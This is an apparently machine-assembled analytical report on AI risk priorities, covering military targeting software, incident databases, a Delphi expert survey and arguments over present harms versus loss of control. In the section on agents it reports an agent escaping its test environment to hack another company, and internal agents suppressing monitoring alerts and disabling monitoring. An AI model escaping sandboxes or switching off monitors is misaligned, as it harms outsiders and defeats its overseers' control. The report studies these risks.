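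Of 100 strikes on people whom Lavender had marked, about ten would have been aimed at the wrong person. The lower of the two limits would have allowed up to 1,500 bystander deaths in the same 100 strikes. Actual deaths may have been far fewer, but a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have lowered that maximum. The software gave the army a much longer list of people to whom it could apply the rule. The sources said that before the war, the army had reserved strikes on named people at home for senior commanders, and officers had researched each target at length.

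### Whether AI targeting has spared civilians

Defenders of AI-supported targeting argue that better information prevents mistakes. Soldiers often kill civilians because they misread a blurred video or don't know that a family has entered a building, and software can monitor more video feeds than a tired analyst can. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

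In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the American research organisation CNA proposed tools such as software that warns of civilians entering the target area or recognises protective symbols like the red cross. Their argument that AI could reduce civilian harm is plausible, given the long record of human errors in war.

The published evidence is mostly about speed. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people in a US Army corps using Maven could match the targeting output of a 2,000-person operation from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could use that efficiency to check each target more carefully, strike more targets, or cut staff. Probasco's comparison doesn't measure the effect on civilians in any of these cases.

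Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer models may be much better. The 60% figure also doesn't distinguish between missing a tank and labelling a bus as a tank, which is the mistake likely to kill civilians.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose using AI to stop strikes, while Maven and Lavender mainly help to start them, so evidence that one use works would be only weak evidence about the other. A military could test the protective use cheaply by running the software on past targets, including known mistakes such as Minab, and counting how many of the mistakes it flags. It would also have to count how many valid targets the software flags, since officers would soon ignore a system that flagged everything.

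Few people outside the military and its suppliers could run such a test. Bot Mutiny reports that the Pentagon is making Maven a programme of record, which secures its long-term use across the armed forces. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, warns that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on testing and overseeing technology they have a financial stake in.

### How much outsiders can find out

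Investigators can establish a good deal without access to secret files. At Minab, they identified the weapon and the aim point from missile fragments, videos and satellite images. Outside casualty counts can also correct official ones. In 2019, Africa Command claimed that its more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had killed no civilians, while Amnesty International alleged that five of them had killed 14, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Weeks later, the command admitted two civilian deaths.

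A crater, however, looks the same whether a model or an analyst proposed the target. Maven's part in the 2019 Syrian attack became public seven years later, and only because Manson's sources disclosed it. Such sources may know one stage of the process well and guess at the others, and they may have reasons to blame a machine, a rival office or a superior. Readers cannot check the error rates these sources report, and even the 90% figure for Lavender depends on who decided that a marked person was a militant.

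Without revealing how its software works, a government could show whether strikes that begin with an AI proposal kill more civilians than other strikes. It would have to publish the number of strikes and civilian deaths in each group. The comparison would still need care, because officers may turn to AI for the targets that are hardest to identify.

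## Incident counts and surveys of what people and experts fear

Few armed forces, employers or welfare agencies publish counts of their software's errors, so outsiders have catalogued reported AI failures and asked experts and the public which risks worry them most.

### What an incident database counts

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts reports from anyone, usually as links to news articles. Editors decide whether each report describes a harm or near miss involving AI, and group all reports of one event into a single entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to scan well over 100,000 news articles a day, pick out those that seem to describe harm from AI and group them by event.

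Stanford University's AI Index counts 362 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The OECD's monitor can log that many in a month or two. Both projects cover incidents worldwide, so the gap comes from how they search and what they accept as an incident.

Neither publishes a total for incidents in which an institution acted on an AI system's score, ranking or match. Many recent entries in the AI Incident Database concern deepfakes and scams rather than systems deployed by employers or welfare agencies, so the overall rise in incidents is weak evidence that harms in hiring or benefits are increasing.

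Both projects depend on journalists to report incidents. Suppose software wrongly stops 10,000 people's benefits every year, and newspapers cover 1% of the cases one year and 2% the next. The database would show a rise from 100 incidents to 200, even though the same number of people lost their benefits. Wrongly rejected job applicants are especially unlikely to appear because they seldom know that software was involved.

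A single entry can also cover one person or hundreds of thousands. The database has one entry for Christopher Gatlin's wrongful arrest and one for Robodebt, which raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. If each of the 15 known wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match had its own entry, and the three welfare scandals had one each, the arrests would make up 83% of the entries, but the people arrested would be only about 0.003% of those harmed. Neither percentage accounts for how badly each person suffered, and 16 months in jail is worse than most of the false debts.

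### How the Delphi study worked

Surveys of experts can cover harms that have not happened yet. The largest recent survey that compares different AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons.

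The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Some volunteered through a public form, and others came through professional networks. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. About 45% of the panel worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies, and 79% lived in Europe or North America. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

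The experts rated 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, but each person rated only those they claimed to know about. As a result, 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems and only 34 to rate environmental harm. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by 2030:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
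| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias |
| 2. Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale |

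The full scale has seven more columns, including privacy and democratic norms. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. A risk could therefore be rated "catastrophic" for a loss of $100 billion, even without mass death.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether small harms should be added together. Robodebt's unlawful debts came to roughly US$1.2 billion, which counts as "severe", but about eighty such schemes would together pass the catastrophic threshold. One panellist did add up harms this way, doubting that modest precautions could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would reach the catastrophic threshold.

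### What the experts feared most

The experts answered twice, first assuming that governments and companies would take no further steps against AI risks ("business as usual"), and then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective steps.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Chance with practical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
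| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills, such as deception or weapon design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to release unsafe systems. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe under business as usual.

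Power centralisation ranked fourth, the highest of the harms that non-agentic systems are said to cause. The study's definition covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources, which is much broader than a vendor's control over how employers rank applicants. Unfair discrimination was not in the top five. The panel put the chance of discrimination causing a catastrophe at between 5% and 10%, even with practical steps to reduce the risk. One expert gave discrimination 70 points for substantial harm, 30 for severe and none for catastrophic.

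Overreliance ranked 20th for severity. The study's definition includes emotional attachment to chatbots as well as misplaced trust in a machine's advice, so the ranking does not reflect automation bias alone.

Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them, is split across several categories, mainly dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. The ranking therefore does not show that the panel put power centralisation ahead of loss of control.

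An average severity can also hide how likely the experts thought a catastrophe was. An expert who splits the points equally between levels 3 and 4 gives an average of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe (level 5). Another who puts 25 points on each of levels 2 to 5 gives the same average but a 25% chance of catastrophe. If the harm were deaths, say 50 at level 3, 1,000 at level 4 and 1 million at level 5, the first expert would expect about 500 deaths and the second about 250,000. If the risks were ranked by chance of catastrophe instead of average severity, AI pursuing its own goals would rank well above false information.

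### How far the experts agreed

The top five average scores differ by only 0.05 points, so their order means little. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, especially for risks with no historical record.

When every panellist could choose three top concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose power centralisation. Random picks would give each risk 12.5%, so even the most common choice was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. Overreliance rose to eighth place in this ranking. People outside a specialty may worry about different things from those inside it, or the severity scale may miss part of what worries them.

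The experts agreed more about who is exposed. They rated AI users and the people affected by AI decisions as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

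One panellist asked whether the survey meant total harm or harm compared with doing without AI, and gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function. The formula overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so these patients miss out on transplants. But the alternative may be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. The survey did not settle the question, so some answers may compare AI with a human baseline while others do not.

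People who specialise in a danger and agree to answer three rounds of questions about it probably worry about it more than most people do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research in which subject experts rated extreme outcomes as much more likely than forecasters with good track records did.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

Some critics argue that talk of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, distracts people from harms such as biased hiring software. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether it has this effect on the public, using three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

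The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes an experiment in which some participants saw news headlines warning of an AI catastrophe. Others saw material on harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation, or on AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group worried more about problems like biased decisions and job losses than about extinction.

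This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. However, people answering a questionnaire can say they worry about every risk at once, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. A few headlines are also much less exposure than years of coverage.

People answer differently when they have to choose between concerns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues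 want a public campaign for AI regulation and regard existential risk as real, so they had no obvious reason to prefer this result. If warnings of extinction barely hold the public's attention, they are unlikely to distract people much from other issues.

### Legislators, funders and researchers

The experiments did not test the people who write laws, award grants or choose research topics. These people have less attention to spare than the participants did. There is little evidence about them, and most of it consists of examples.

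President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after prominent warnings about extinction that spring, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme dangers. The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later focused more on extreme dangers, which were the subject of three of its four roundtables on risk. The fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international and national processes were better suited to those issues.

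The official reasons for delaying parts of the EU's AI Act do not suggest that concern about extreme risks crowded out attention to other harms. Duties for the makers of the largest general-purpose models began in August 2025, while lawmakers postponed those for hiring and welfare systems to December 2027. The reasons given were unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, not a change of mind about which risks matter. Connecticut passed its law on hiring software in 2026, when warnings about extreme risks had not subsided.

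Some grants went up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, democracy and workers. These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, at least in 2023. But they cover only a few large donors, and they can't show whether funding would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

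There is even less evidence about researchers. Members of the Delphi panel claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks on average, so many of them evidently follow both kinds of danger, but this doesn't show how much time they spend on each. A proper test would track what researchers publish, and what funders and legislators spend time and money on, before and after a surge of interest in existential risk. It would then compare the trend with that of a similar field that had no such surge.

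### What opinions can settle

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why informed people reach opposite conclusions about AI. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. The guests differed mainly over forecasts and causes when discussing existential risk and jobs, but values and definitions mattered more when they discussed AI companionship.

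Two of the guests, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a cross-section of experts, and in about three-quarters of the arguments the software had to infer premises that speakers left unstated. Still, if the pattern is real, more database entries about wrongful arrests would not narrow the two men's disagreement, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet.

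Disputes about fraud scores and hiring software are easier to resolve because the systems are already in use. Once someone has measured how often a fraud score is wrong, a panel's estimate adds very little. Opinions are still useful on questions that measurement can't answer, such as how many needless investigations are acceptable to catch one fraud. The public has as much standing as experts to answer those questions.

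The Delphi forecasts will be hard to check even in 2030. The panel's probabilities for all 24 risks add up to an expected number of more than one catastrophe, with or without practical steps, but that does not mean the panel thought a catastrophe likely. The risks are probably linked, and one event could count under several headings. For example, a cyberattack might also involve a dangerous capability. In an extreme case, if each risk had a 10% chance and all 24 could only happen together, the expected number would be 2.4 catastrophes, yet there would be a 90% chance of none. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was, so five years without one would not show that the panel was wrong.

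## Arguments about which AI risks deserve priority

Funders, legislators and researchers have to decide before 2030, when the Delphi panel's predictions can be checked, how much attention to give fraud scores and hiring software and how much to give AI systems that might one day escape human control. People who know the same facts reach opposite answers because they disagree about whether institutions will keep correcting their mistakes, and about how far an unlikely but enormous harm should outweigh a smaller, certain one.

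### Present harms first

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) speak for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but their work concerns "real, current, and immediate challenges". When a system issues false welfare debts, investigators can count the victims and trace the fault without relying on forecasts. The victims often have little power to demand a correction themselves.

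Loi and colleagues object mainly to the arithmetic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. If, for illustration, a trillion people could live in future centuries, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, a larger benefit than any reform of a welfare agency could offer. They add that the probabilities come from polling experts about something that has never happened, so the result is a guess even though it looks like a measurement.

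Critics also find the focus on extinction suspiciously convenient: "Longtermist ethics conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models." Companies keep their profits unless AI escapes control, at which point profits no longer matter. A company can therefore look responsible by paying for research on extinction while nobody audits its other products. But a convenient argument can still be true, and loss of control has begun to have legal consequences for companies. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI after one of its agents broke into another company's servers. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

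How well a harm is documented is also an imperfect guide to its priority. A town that builds a flood barrier in time has no victims to show that the barrier was needed, and it would have waited if it had addressed only documented harms.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also rank harms from institutions above loss of control, but they base this on a prediction about how technology spreads. In April 2025 they proposed treating AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the core of the idea: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed."

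They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. A laboratory builds a more capable model, and a vendor turns it into a product, such as a tool for summarising benefit claims. Caseworkers then learn when to trust the tool. Finally, the agency rewrites its procedures, and parliament may have to change the law. Each stage takes time and gives somebody a chance to object.

Access to a tool is a poor measure of its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, including criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

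Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI keeps spreading as it has so far, discrimination, inequality and concentrated power matter far more than a machine takeover, because they come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements gave astronomers the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor want research that could resolve the uncertainty about misalignment in the same way. Meanwhile, they recommend improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to absorb harm and recover.

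Some critics dislike the name "AI as normal technology." *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the advanced AI in the original essay would think almost as generally as a person, and asks how anyone could call that normal. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

A more serious problem is that if they are wrong, the evidence would arrive only after the effects on society had occurred. Their prediction concerns those effects, so they can consistently say that a breakthrough in capability shouldn't change people's minds. They make one exception, for AI that improves itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" of this kind.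 He takes the possibility seriously but said he was not losing much sleep over it.

### Loss of control first

People who prioritize loss of control think such a discontinuity is likely enough to plan for. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes two of the best known, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom warned in 2002 that people might give a superintelligent machine "goals that lead it to annihilate humankind". Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history".

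The two main premises of their argument are that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a pointless one, and that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible has reason, even if it doesn't hate anyone, to stop people from turning it off and eventually to use up the materials they need to live.

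The argument for prioritizing risks from capable AI agents rests on the size and permanence of the possible harm. Robodebt's surviving victims got a royal commission and a refund, but nobody could investigate or compensate for human extinction. A faulty fraud-scoring system also repeats the same error until somebody fixes it, whereas a capable agent might resist correction.

Systems without goals of their own could also contribute to a disaster on that scale, but in fewer ways. Dictators have always needed soldiers, informers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and scoring would let a much smaller group keep control, perhaps indefinitely. In a nuclear crisis, a government with software that finds hidden missiles could be tempted to strike first. In both cases people supply the goals and the plan, as they did with Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges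 in about 2010.

Other harms from narrow systems look more manageable. People learn to avoid addictive products, engineers can build backups for a centrally controlled power grid, and voters can demand redistribution as long as they still have political power. This reasoning is speculative, but it implies a ranking of non-agentic risks. Mass surveillance and military software would come first, and a biased hiring tool would come near the bottom unless it helped somebody seize power permanently.

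For years, the case for worrying about agents relied heavily on thought experiments, but there are now real incidents to support it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California also alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, which is a reasonable legal defence but does not make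 the risk less worrying.

This evidence supports some steps of the argument better than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes four steps: an initial failure, its spread, people's failure to stop it, and the permanent loss of any chance to recover. It argues that evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. The Hugging Face hack is strong evidence that an agent can get past a barrier and harm an outsider, but it isn't an example of an agent that people were unable to stop. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know how many tests OpenAI ran or how serious each case was.

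### What capable agents change

The hack is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety than for their views on diffusion. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without first giving it the right goals "doesn't even seem particularly hard". An isolated test environment, one of the most basic means of control, failed at a leading company. They could reply that this was a common kind of computer security failure and that better security will fix it. That reply will look right if such escapes become rarer as agents become more capable.

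The spread of agents is harder to judge. More than 20,000 companies use LinkedIn's agentic hiring tools. By Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, this is deployment rather than diffusion, because the figure doesn't show how many hiring decisions the tools affect or whether the companies have changed how they work.

Institutions' use of AI might lag behind its capability partly because AI agents are unreliable. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 37% of tasks, so a welfare agency would be foolish to depend on it. At 99.9% per step, it completes about 90%, and the agency might hand over most of an office's work. Steady progress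 in the laboratory could therefore change how institutions operate suddenly, and faster than the history of electricity would suggest.

Fraud scores and rankings remain relevant as institutions adopt agents, because agents often begin with one. If 85% of a score's flags are wrong, as in the earlier example of a screen for rare fraud, an agent that builds a case from every flag will start 85% of its cases against honest people. It might read the evidence and drop many of those cases, or it might write a convincing file for each. As institutions combine the two kinds of system, having someone with the time and authority to review a case before the institution acts matters more than which kind of system made the mistake.

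### How smaller harms might add up

The positions so far treat everyday harms and existential catastrophe as competing priorities, but Kasirzadeh argues that the first could lead to the second. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society's ability to recover, until an event that society would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated news has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and people riot. Governments that nobody trusts cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

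Loi and colleagues propose a shorter path to catastrophe, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world cannot deal with an existential threat. They consider this path about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society has 100 units of resilience, loses 5 a year to AI-related disruptions and rebuilds 5. It can go on like that forever. Now suppose that each year it instead rebuilds 5% of whatever resilience it has left. At 100 units, repairs still match losses. But if a single shock takes it down to 90, it rebuilds only 4.5 units the next year and loses 5. The shortfall grows by 5% a year, and after about 28 years resilience has fallen to 60, without any further shock. The accumulative hypothesis depends on something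 like this second case, in which damage to courts, newspapers and elections makes later damage harder to repair.

Serious harm can also provoke repair. The Dutch benefits affair brought down a government, and Robodebt led to a royal commission. The small effects in the short news-feed experiments give only weak support to the claim that ranking software is eroding public trust.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when one region's outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic supports the claim that disruption spreads rapidly and is some evidence against the claim that collapse would be permanent.

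Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring and simulations, but leaves the thresholds for collapse to later work. Without them, a government cannot tell how close society is to collapse. The scenario also relies on agents at crucial points, including AI-powered botnets that attack infrastructure. Biased scores and intrusive surveillance help weaken society but do not trigger its collapse.

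### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a single decisive event. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If machines fill these roles better and more cheaply, that need disappears, along with much of the pressure to treat people well.

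Competition then makes the change hard to refuse. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. As AI-run companies grow richer, they can pay for lobbying and publicity that weaken the remaining limits. In the milder version, people live comfortably but no longer influence society's direction. In the extreme version, they cannot afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

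Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. They also note that South Korea and Taiwan, which needed educated workers, became democracies about two generations after investing in them. But people have not gained rights only by being useful. Britain abolished its slave trade at considerable expense, even though enslaved people had very little bargaining power. If moral pressure alone can achieve that, people might keep some of their rights after losing economic importance.

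Non-agentic systems fit the early steps toward disempowerment quite well. Robodebt, for example, ran without the clerks who might have questioned its calculations. The later steps require machines that can replace people at nearly every kind of work, and a fraud score cannot do that. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that handing over authority becomes disempowerment only if people lose every realistic way of taking it back.

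In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and Narayanan argue that AI does not have to replace workers, because developers can choose to build AI that makes them more capable instead. The claim about competition could still hold, since a company that prefers to keep its workers may lose to one that replaces them.

This theory predicts that workers' share of national income will fall, which statisticians can check. According to Kulveit and colleagues, American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A long, steep fall would support their argument, but it would not show whether people had also lost political influence.

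### Whether institutions will keep correcting their mistakes

People who put loss of control first often assume that society can fix institutional harms later. Australia did correct the fault in Robodebt, its automated welfare debt scheme, but the government stopped the scheme five years after its own lawyers' first warning, much too late for the people who died. A society can therefore be able to correct an institutional harm even when the correction comes too late to help the victims.

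The speed at which institutions introduce AI systems also affects the total harm to society. If they introduce one seriously faulty system a year and take five years to stop each one, about five are running at any time. If they introduce four a year and still take five years to stop each one, about 20 are running. Each fault can still be corrected, but the total harm is four times as large. Cheap software makes it easier to introduce new systems but does little to speed up court cases over faulty ones.

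Correcting institutional harms also depends on independent courts and a free press, which AI might weaken. A country without them could have run a scheme like Robodebt for decades. The assumption that institutional harms can wait is therefore reasonable in a working democracy but much weaker elsewhere, so even someone who cares only about extinction has some reason to protect the courts and the press.

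### Whether the remedies compete

A fifth position holds that the argument over priorities is partly unnecessary because both kinds of harm share causes. Institutions deploy systems before testing them properly, and companies control the evidence about what went wrong. According to Smalley, California complains that OpenAI refused to provide information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Job applicants suing Workday make a similar complaint about its bias tests.

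| Remedy | Harm from scores and rankings | Loss of control over agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of incidents | Exposes a fault that repeats across many cases | Exposes escapes and disabled monitoring |
| Access for independent testers | Reveals error rates and bias | Reveals dangerous behaviour before release |
| Staff with time and power to stop a system | Helps a lot | Helps if the agent cannot evade them |
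| Quick appeals and compensation | Helps a lot | Helps little |
| Secure test environments for agents | Helps little | Helps a lot |
| Limiting who may build powerful models | May concentrate influence further | May help |
| Releasing powerful models openly | May spread influence more widely | May make control impossible |

The first three remedies support the common-causes position. The next two compete only for money and attention. The last two conflict directly, and more funding would not remove the conflict. Kasirzadeh suggests central oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to controls on nuclear weapons, and many separate bodies that each watch for harm in their own sector. This might work, but Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, because many products would share any weakness in one model.

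Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could inform each other. They think cooperation breaks down when one side treats existential risk as categorically more important, because present harms can then never take priority. They also object to the funding, citing $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. That figure does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to welfare claimants, and surveys have so far found little sign that fear of extinction crowds out public concern about other harms. Narayanan and Kapoor have been preparing a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, which published a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence. If people who disagree that much can agree on some policies, disagreement about the distant future need not delay action on the first three rows of the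 table.

### An expected-loss comparison

When remedies do compete, choosing between them requires comparing the harms. A common method is to multiply the size of each harm by its probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that faulty scores and rankings harm 2 million people a year for ten years, and that each loses the equivalent of 18 days, or 0.05 years, of healthy life. Suppose also that each person a catastrophe kills would otherwise have lived another 40 years.

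| Case | Calculation | Expected loss in years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional errors | 2 million × 10 × 0.05 | 1 million |
| 1% chance that AI kills a million people | 1% × 1 million × 40 | 400,000 |
| 1% chance that AI kills everyone | 1% × 8 billion × 40 | 3.2 billion |
| One-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone | 0.0001% × 8 billion × 40 | 320,000 |

In the table, which counts only people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction is over 3,000 times as bad as the institutional errors. Rejecting longtermism is therefore not enough to put present harms first. They would rank first only if the probability of extinction were below about one in 320,000, or one in 32,000 if institutional errors did ten times as much harm. The ranking depends mainly on the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure, and hardly at all on the harm from institutional errors, which is the best-measured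 input.

Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore reject the calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but there are no earlier cases of AI takeover to count, which is a good reason to distrust any particular figure, including a very low one. A government still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk of loss of control, even without an estimate. If it spends nothing, it is acting as if the risk were tiny or the money would achieve nothing.

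Loi and colleagues raise a different objection, which better data would not resolve. They hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. On that view, a government must stop a scheme like Robodebt because it is unjust, whatever else the money could fund. This is convincing as a limit on what governments may do to people, but it is less helpful to a foundation choosing between two good projects that violate no one's rights.

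### Where the next ten million dollars should go

Funders can choose between risks by comparing how much harm the next unit of effort would prevent in each area, which economists call the marginal benefit of that effort. Even a reliable estimate of total harm is not enough to make this choice, because more money might not reduce a huge problem, while a smaller one may have a cheap solution that nobody has paid for.

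Take the institutional errors from the first row above and the catastrophe that kills a million people from the second. Suppose each additional $10 million prevents this much expected loss (again, invented figures):

| Years of life saved by | Institutional errors | Catastrophe that kills a million |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Second $10 million | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Third $10 million | 5,000 | 10,000 |

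A funder with $30 million would save 70,000 years of life by spending it all on institutional errors, the larger problem, or 60,000 by spending it all on the catastrophe. The best split, $10 million on institutions and $20 million on the catastrophe, would save 100,000. Most of the money goes to the smaller problem because the cheapest improvements to institutions run out quickly.

If the chance of extinction is 1%, $10 million would have to reduce that risk by only one part in 64,000 to match the best entry in the table. Nobody could detect such a small effect or even be sure of its direction, so the low threshold is not an overwhelming case for spending the money there. For example, a safety technique might make agents more controllable and so persuade a company to release a dangerous one sooner. High stakes are a good reason to look hard for projects that reduce the risk of extinction,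 but they don't show that a particular project will reduce it.

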